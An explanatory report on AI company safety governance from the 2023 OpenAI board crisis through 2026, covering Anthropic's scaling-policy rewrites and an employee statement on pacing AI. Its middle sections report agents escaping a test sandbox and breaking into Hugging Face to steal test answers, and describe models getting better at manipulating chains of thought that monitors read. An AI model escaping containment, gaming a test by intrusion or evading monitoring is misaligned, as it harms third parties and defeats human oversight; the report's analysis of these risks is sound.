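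Greg Brockman, whom the board had also removed as its chair, resigned in protest. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed it. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats.

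Most of the evidence that has come out since the board crisis is about whether board members could believe what Altman told them. Many people had assumed that the board was trying to stop something dangerous.

### Was the dismissal about safety?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of worries about the safety of OpenAI's products, "the pace of development" or the company's finances. OpenAI did not explain in the summary why trust had broken down. The lawyers also found that the old board had acted within its powers, but hastily and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

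Toner gave her explanation in a podcast that May. Fortune (2024) quotes her saying that Altman had withheld information for years, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* quotes Altman's reply that the underlying model had been available for about eight months and that he had talked a lot with the board about a release plan. Both accounts could be true, because Altman could have discussed a plan without telling directors that a launch was about to happen. ChatGPT's builders had not considered it a new kind of risk, so the omission is better evidence of poor communication than of danger.

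Toner also said Altman had often given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well they worked, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. This can be reconciled with WilmerHale's conclusion, because directors responsible for overseeing safety have a reason to replace a chief executive they can't believe, even if they think his current products are harmless.

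Toner's October 2023 paper discussed costly signals, which are promises or actions that are believable because the person making them stands to lose something. It compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT with Anthropic's restraint. Toner says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. She also says they were already seriously discussing his dismissal and that the press has made too much of the paper.

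More evidence came from a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, alleging that they had betrayed the company's non-profit mission. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI leaders to attack Altman's credibility.

Sutskever confirmed under oath writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and mentioned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite",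 according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

The clearest link between Altman's dismissal and safety is that Microsoft had tried out GPT-4 in India before a safety board run jointly by Microsoft and OpenAI had approved it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes this as one of the red flags that led to the dismissal. Microsoft failed to follow a safety procedure, but nobody has suggested that GPT-4 escaped anyone's control.

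| Claim about the dismissal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The board no longer trusted Altman | WilmerHale's review and sworn testimony agree |
| Altman misled the board about safety processes | Toner says so; Altman denies trying to deceive the board |
| A skipped safety check added to the board's doubts | TechCrunch's report on the trial supports this |
| The board feared that a particular AI system was about to become uncontrollable | An inference; WilmerHale found that safety concerns were not the reason |

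These witnesses were not neutral, since some had lost a power struggle with Altman. But several people who had worked closely with him described similar behaviour, so their accounts are hard to dismiss as one person's grudge. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The jurors decided Musk's claims, not whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

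Toner and McCauley concluded in The Economist that oversight by a company's own board was not enough, because self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Board Found Out About the Launch of ChatGPT on Twitter* excerpts their article.

### The end of Superalignment

Sutskever never returned to work after the crisis. Kahn's sources said he had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Five of them said the team's difficulties worsened after the crisis in November, but another said the difficulties had existed from the beginning.

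Sutskever formally left in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. In a series of posts, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Leike urged his former colleagues to "act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing" (Goldman, 2024), but did not tell them to quit. He joined Anthropic within two weeks.

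Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted to focus on rigorously testing the models they were building, rather than on theories about how to make much more powerful ones safe. There was a reasonable scientific case for this, and after ChatGPT came out Leike himself had defended learning from systems already in use. But the Superalignment team also ran experiments, and needed chips for them.

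OpenAI continued alignment research, and later announced a $7.5 million grant to an international fund, created by the UK AI Security Institute, for independent alignment research. It also said that laboratories like itself were uniquely placed to do research that required frontier models and a lot of computing power. This had also been the argument for giving the Superalignment team its 20% share of computing power.

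### The right to warn

Few former employees had criticized OpenAI publicly before May 2024, but this is poor evidence that they were content. Kahn reports that departing staff had to sign an agreement with a clause barring them from ever disparaging the company. If they broke the clause, or even acknowledged it existed, OpenAI could take back their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. They would also lose this equity if they refused to sign.

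Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on governance and forecasting, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned, but he was willing to lose the money to be able to speak about the danger. He told the news site Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI".

After Vox reported the terms, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would change its paperwork. Vox then reported that he had signed company documents granting such powers a year earlier, though he may not have read them closely. OpenAI soon released most former staff from the clause, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

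On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, one worked at Google DeepMind and one had previously worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. It listed dangers ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to losing control of autonomous AI systems, which the signatories thought could lead to human extinction.

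They argued that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems and had little obligation to tell anyone. Ordinary whistleblower laws were not much help because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The letter asked companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation for such criticism by taking away people's equity
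- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
- a culture in which staff can discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, which its board had announced along with WilmerHale's findings, but a company-run hotline does not help someone whose concern is about the company's leaders. The clearest change was to exit agreements. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises that any non-disparagement clause it uses will not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. Employees of both companies could now speak more freely, so more public criticism after mid-2024 does not by itself mean that they had become more worried.

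### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy defined AI safety levels, modelled loosely on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stricter precautions for more capable models. Claude was then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. It would meet the second condition if it succeeded on half of a set of tasks.

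Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to secure it well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal it, and experts had to test the model intensively before its release. The company promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them got ahead of its ability to follow these rules. It also said that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

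Anthropic advertised the promise, calling it "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government. But Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

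| Version | Date | Changes most relevant to pausing or losing control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safety measures fall behind; early signs of self-copying trigger stricter rules |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Self-copying now leads to more tests instead of automatically triggering stricter rules; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; widens the exception for competitors |
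| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below it |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security at level 3 no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the general promise to pause |

Some of the early changes were sensible corrections. By October 2024 Anthropic had concluded that the self-copying abilities it first chose as a threshold were not dangerous enough to need level 3 precautions. It also admitted to small lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. The May 2025 change drew more suspicion because it came about a week before Anthropic released its first model with level 3 safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticized the company for it. Anthropic said the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, rather than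 from the few employees capable of stealing a model.

### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, divided the old policy in two. One part lists what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do, such as maintaining its level 3 protections. The other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to do all of that alone.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Tests were less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, though these results did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness. The strictest precautions might also be impossible for one company. The research organization RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not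 possible".

The policy itself adds the argument that if careful companies stopped and careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do research on the most advanced systems. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic already knew it had competitors when it promised in 2023 to pause.

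Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old rules distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. Deciding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop for years, so staff had a strong incentive to decide that it hadn't. He had been pushing for the change for about a year. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing or nearly pausing.

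So Anthropic withdrew the promise when it was becoming likely to matter. That does not make Karnofsky's argument wrong, since a rule that rewards people for underestimating danger is a bad safety rule. But he has a stake in the matter, because he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

The new policy still requires a delay if Anthropic has a clear lead in developing an AI system that could do the work of a top research team, or if every competitor with such a system has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. It does not promise a delay if several companies are at a similar stage and some are careless, the kind of race that worried many supporters of the pause letter. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate.

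The rewrite also changed the rules about AI that might act against its developers. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but said it was getting harder to be confident about such decisions. Two weeks later the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and turned the required explanation into a recommendation for the industry, but it also added a category for sabotage by AI. Anthropic promised to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and had already published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage without being required to.

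Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep. But they note that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. A report that finds the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway would have less effect.

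Critics felt deceived, and one wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky replied that his writing had always included escape clauses, and that he had never expected companies to pause voluntarily while others continued. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression it had given. Readers had good reason to believe the promise, since as late as May 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

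### Departures from Anthropic in early 2026

On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a public letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to act on their values, at Anthropic as well as elsewhere. He did not accuse the company of breaking a particular promise.

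The announcement came two weeks before Anthropic published its new policy. Sharma may have known about the rewrite, but he did not give it as a reason in his letter.

Dylan Scandinaro also left Anthropic that month, to lead OpenAI's preparations for dangerous AI capabilities. Altman said the hire would let him "sleep better tonight", TechCrunch reports. A count of safety staff leaving Anthropic would not distinguish between the two departures, even though Scandinaro moved to another laboratory to continue working on AI risk.

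### Did the worried people leave, or did acting on worry become more expensive?

One explanation for the weakened promises is that worried people leave, so the people who stay are less worried. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had left by August 2024. But not all of them left in protest. John Schulman, who moved to Anthropic that month, wrote that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research.

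Losing 14 people can hardly change the average opinion of a large company. If all 14 put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and OpenAI's other 756 employees put it at 5%, their departure would lower the company's average from 5.8% to 5%. Losing people who could win arguments would have a bigger effect, as the Superalignment team found after losing Sutskever. Nobody surveyed the staff before and after these departures, so there is no direct evidence that those who stayed were less worried.

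Anthropic also weakened its safety promises, even though it attracted people who were worried about safety. Leike and Schulman both went there, and its founders had left OpenAI over similar concerns. This suggests that the departure of worried staff is not the main reason companies break their promises.

The other explanation is that people stayed just as worried, but commercial success made acting on their concern more expensive. When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI was arranging a sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. At the 2026 trial, Sutskever estimated his stake at about $7 billion, ABC7 News reports. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who had worked on safety, said his was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

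Sutskever's reversal shows how the prospect of worse consequences can change what someone does without changing what they think. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been considering his concerns about Altman for about a year before the dismissal. He testified that he then supported Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Money may not have been the main consideration for everyone who supported the return. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing OpenAI for AGI, testified that she signed the letter to bring Altman back because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

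The promises that the companies kept and broke also fit this explanation. Anthropic kept its level 3 safeguards, which it says it could put in place at reasonable cost, and withdrew a promise that could have stopped its business for years. OpenAI continued to publish safety tests but did not give Superalignment the promised chips, which its product teams also wanted.

But it is not clear that the worry stayed the same. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not think the catastrophic risk from existing systems was high. He also thought it would be a mistake, even for safety, for one company to pause alone, because other companies would carry on and the public might see the pause as a false alarm. Someone can sincerely change their mind about what helps while remaining just as afraid, but outsiders would find this very hard to distinguish from giving in to commercial pressure, because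 both lead to the same decision. Anthropic's promise to delay if it gains a clear lead could help them tell the difference, since a company with no close competitor would lose much less by stopping.

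## The 2026 employee statement on pacing AI and the warnings around it

On 28 July 2026, five months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, its chief executive and 1,133 other people at AI companies asked for a way to slow the whole industry down, but not for an immediate slowdown. Within six weeks, OpenAI's chief scientist had warned that no laboratory could responsibly keep going at full speed for much longer, an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both temporarily stopped some of their work.

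### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause. By then Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic thought AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Each generation of AI would help build the next, so progress could keep getting faster.

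According to Fudan University's summary, Anthropic argued that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without improving safety much. Leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop together and be able to check on one another. The company loosely modeled this on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles but gave few specifics, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

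On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills. They reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable research prototype. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Axios adds that the agents also got into at least one other company, Modal Labs. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also left test environments and entered real computer systems.

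The break-in does not meet the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, because people stopped the agents without ruinous losses. But it came much closer than Microsoft's Bing chatbot did. The agents were able to get past their restrictions and tended to do so, and for several days the company running them did not know what they had done. The break-in also partly bears out Hinton's 2023 argument that AI would adopt harmful subgoals in pursuit of a harmless goal. The agents broke in to get a better test score, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. However, they did not try to gain lasting power, the part of Hinton's argument that most researchers had doubted.

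OpenAI said that "no models planned for upcoming release" had taken part, which was consistent with its account only because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. The company deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. Nolan reports that OpenAI had not confirmed whether the episode had crossed the threshold.

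### What the signatories asked for

The employees published their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a week after OpenAI's disclosure. They reasoned that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could predict how much this would speed up AI progress. They warned that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control them. They thought society might need more time, but that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and that the tools for a coordinated slowdown did not exist.

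They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean influencing when AI above a certain capability level is developed, in a given country or worldwide. The signatories did not say what the tools should be, when anyone should use them or who would decide.

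Axios compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer to slow down together. Many signatories, however, describe an easier problem, in which each company would slow down if it were sure the others were doing the same. Reliable inspections might then be enough. A true prisoner's dilemma would also require penalties, because a company that knew its competitors had slowed would be tempted to pull ahead. The phrase "technical and governance tools" covers both cases.

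The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz admired the statement's wording. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, he argued that it separated preparing to slow down from doing so, and avoided spelling out the threat to human survival, so that people who disagreed about both could sign. He also quoted Nate Soares, who gave the talk at Harvard and thought the signatories were "softpedaling". Soares noted that they began by calling a good outcome "not guaranteed", when experts disagreed about whether the chance of destroying civilization was nearer 2% or 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, someone would close it immediately. Soares suspected that "emerging risks" meant recent break-ins to most readers and the replacement of humanity to many signatories. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate, but thought it was worth accepting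 to get so many signatures.

### Who signed, and what it shows

The signatories included Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. John Schulman and Jan Leike, who had worked on ChatGPT, also signed. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement on the day it came out. It had 1,134 signatures that day, 1,171 the next day and 1,386 by 19 September, when the list in *Pacing the Frontier* also included Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever.

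Mowshowitz reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatures from each company on the first evening with the number of its employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

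These are rough estimates. Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which would also pick up mentions in the comments. A copy of the list saved that evening by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* has slightly fewer signatures (533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google), but this hardly changes the percentages. The figure for Google is probably too high, because some of its signatories worked outside DeepMind, such as in its cloud business. Another 62 people signed from Meta, but there is no comparable count of its AI staff. If the names added by September were split between companies in the same proportions, Anthropic's share would still be only about 12%.

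The 90% of Anthropic's employees who did not sign were not necessarily unconcerned. Mowshowitz thought the organizers had concentrated on senior people, and many others may never have been asked. The headcounts also include salespeople and recruiters, although some of them signed. An employee might also have refused because they thought the statement was too weak.

A signature also does not show how worried someone was. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but it would be negligent to have no plan for it. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Another colleague, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and looked forward to a galaxy shared with many superintelligences. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy outside the companies, told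 Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

Signing also carried little risk. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the "right to warn" letter in 2024 did so anonymously. Of the first 1,134 people to sign the 2026 statement, 867 gave their names, but by then their employers agreed with them. According to Axios, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The names are therefore good evidence that it had become acceptable inside these companies to talk about slowing down, but not of how many employees would have done so against their managers' wishes.

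Not every manager agreed. Meta's chief scientist had signed the statement, but Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, argued the same day that preaching doom and centralizing regulation was itself more dangerous.

### How the appeal differed from 2023

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
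|---|---|---|
| Who could sign | Anyone | Employees of AI companies, after an identity check |
| Position of OpenAI and Anthropic | Their chief executives did not sign | Both companies endorsed it |
| What prompted it | GPT-4 and the race between laboratories | Automated AI research, then the Hugging Face break-in |
| Request | Stop training stronger models for six months | Develop the means to slow down later |
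| Addressed to | Laboratories, with governments as a fallback | The US government |

The 2026 statement asked for less than the pause letter had, although its signers had more to be alarmed about. The modest request helps explain why so many insiders signed. They had also come to believe that their own companies could not act alone, so many of them would have thought it pointless to demand that laboratories simply stop.

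Amodei gave a different reason for rejecting a pause in 2023 and supporting a slowdown now. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that the earlier pause "made little sense" because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a six-month pause in 2023, but it does not justify waiting until 2026 to start developing ways of slowing down, since developing them could take years.

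ChatGPT's success had intensified the competitive pressure that the signatories complained about. But none of them had needed ChatGPT to recognize that AI might be dangerous, and the events that prompted their statement came more than three years after its release.

### Pachocki, Coxon and Hubinger

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time, on 3 September. Three days later, Pachocki published an essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), on the company's website. He recalled spending a night at the office in 2023, after early results with models that reason step by step, trying to take in that he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". He now expected the current speed of progress to continue into recursive self-improvement.

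Much of the essay is about alignment and monitoring. OpenAI had invested heavily in reading its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, to catch bad intentions. Pachocki reported that this was becoming less effective. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese attack on the essay, says he gave the reasons that reasoning was increasingly mixed up with conversation and tool use, that models were getting better at manipulating their reasoning, and that they could do more of it without writing it down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his conclusion that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. He wanted voluntary slowdowns, international coordination and binding safety standards, and wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if it had to.

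He planned to solve the problem by building automated researchers to work on alignment, much as the Superalignment team had hoped to do in 2023. The Chinese critic objected that this meant using a machine nobody understood to solve the problem of not understanding it. He also saw a contradiction in Pachocki's best argument for continuing, that the world would need advanced AI to defend itself against other advanced AI. He wrote that a company that says it must be fastest and that everyone should slow down can only act on the first claim.

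The first objection is serious but not decisive, since people can sometimes check work they could not have done themselves, and the Superalignment team had some success using weak supervisors for stronger models. The second objection describes OpenAI's behaviour that week quite well. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, points out that on the day the essay appeared, the company reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every human workday. The company also announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern".

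On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and thought neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no one else to be as careful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he urged researchers still at the laboratories to consider whether to keep working quietly or call for different conditions. He told The Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

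Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but kept his job. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the chance at over 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger and Coxon, who felt he had to leave, had both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July.

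Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with the median answer of 10% from AI researchers in 2022, when AI Impacts asked them about losing control of AI. The numbers are similar, but Hubinger's claim is stronger. He was talking about everyone dying within ten years, while the survey question set no time limit and counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, added in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". No survey has measured opinion inside the frontier laboratories, so his claim would fill an important gap if true. But it is one person's impression, and he may know the most worried people best because his team works on overseeing AI.

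Coxon's post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios, and people who had never heard the term p(doom) began discussing it. They encountered a confusing set of estimates: Hinton had given a 10 to 20% chance of extinction, Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%, and Amodei had spoken of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which need not mean that anyone dies. People in AI laboratories can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about something without precedent, but the public heard it as they would a one-in-ten chance of disaster announced by an aircraft maker's head of safety.

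That same week Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He wrote that if people built superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expected that "we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die.

### Warning in public, lobbying in private

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote that technology companies had a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

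OpenAI replied, according to Axios, that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Ball told Axios that he would prefer to have such a policy and that the lack of one was "the big issue", at OpenAI and elsewhere. This was candid but did not address Bores's complaint about the company's resistance to audits.

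A company can support international tools for slowing AI and sincerely oppose a particular state's audit law, for instance because fifty different laws would be hard to follow. But supporting the tools requires nothing of a company until they exist, while an audit would burden it immediately. Bores's charge is therefore a good reason to judge the companies by which binding rules they accept. It has little bearing on the employees who signed, most of whom have no part in lobbying.

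Other critics thought the warnings were advertising. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and some people thought Hubinger's post was calculated to make its product seem powerful. Others saw the post as a public relations disaster. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon denied his fears were a "marketing stunt". He had resigned and was urging his former colleagues to think about what they were doing, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to promote Anthropic. A company would also probably not want investors to learn that it had no plan for controlling its future products.

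The suspicion fits official statements better. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in June that he did not think Anthropic's proposal was "a genuine call to slow down", because Amodei seemed to want to continue at full speed. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists further complaints about the July statement, including that the companies wanted to write their own regulations and were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Huxiu's critic argued that audits and mandatory standards would fix the leaders' position in law, because a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down.

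Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. He answers that commercial success gives the company influence over other AI companies. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few recruits did so, those companies became much more interested in the practices they named. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

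### What the companies gave up

Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause model training and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Axios describes a narrower pause, covering parts of the company's frontier development. Nolan reports that on 28 August, 38 days after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Any company might stop work to investigate a serious security failure, so the pause is only modest evidence that OpenAI was willing to give up progress for fear of losing control of AI.

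Anthropic also changed its pace temporarily while it investigated its own incidents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step. But he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions". He also thought the companies were still not using the time to put serious preventive controls in place.

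In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

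Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Anthropic now had a share price to protect, since the announcement came less than two weeks after its stock market debut.

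Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research, so it could keep finding better methods to use when the run began.

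Both assessments could be right, because a delay can lose a company customers and prestige without much changing when dangerous AI arrives. What Anthropic gave up matters more as evidence of conviction, and it was a larger sacrifice than signing a statement. How much the delay protects against losing control depends more on the days gained and on any improvements the company makes in security and alignment, which the model's estimate of capabilities does not include.

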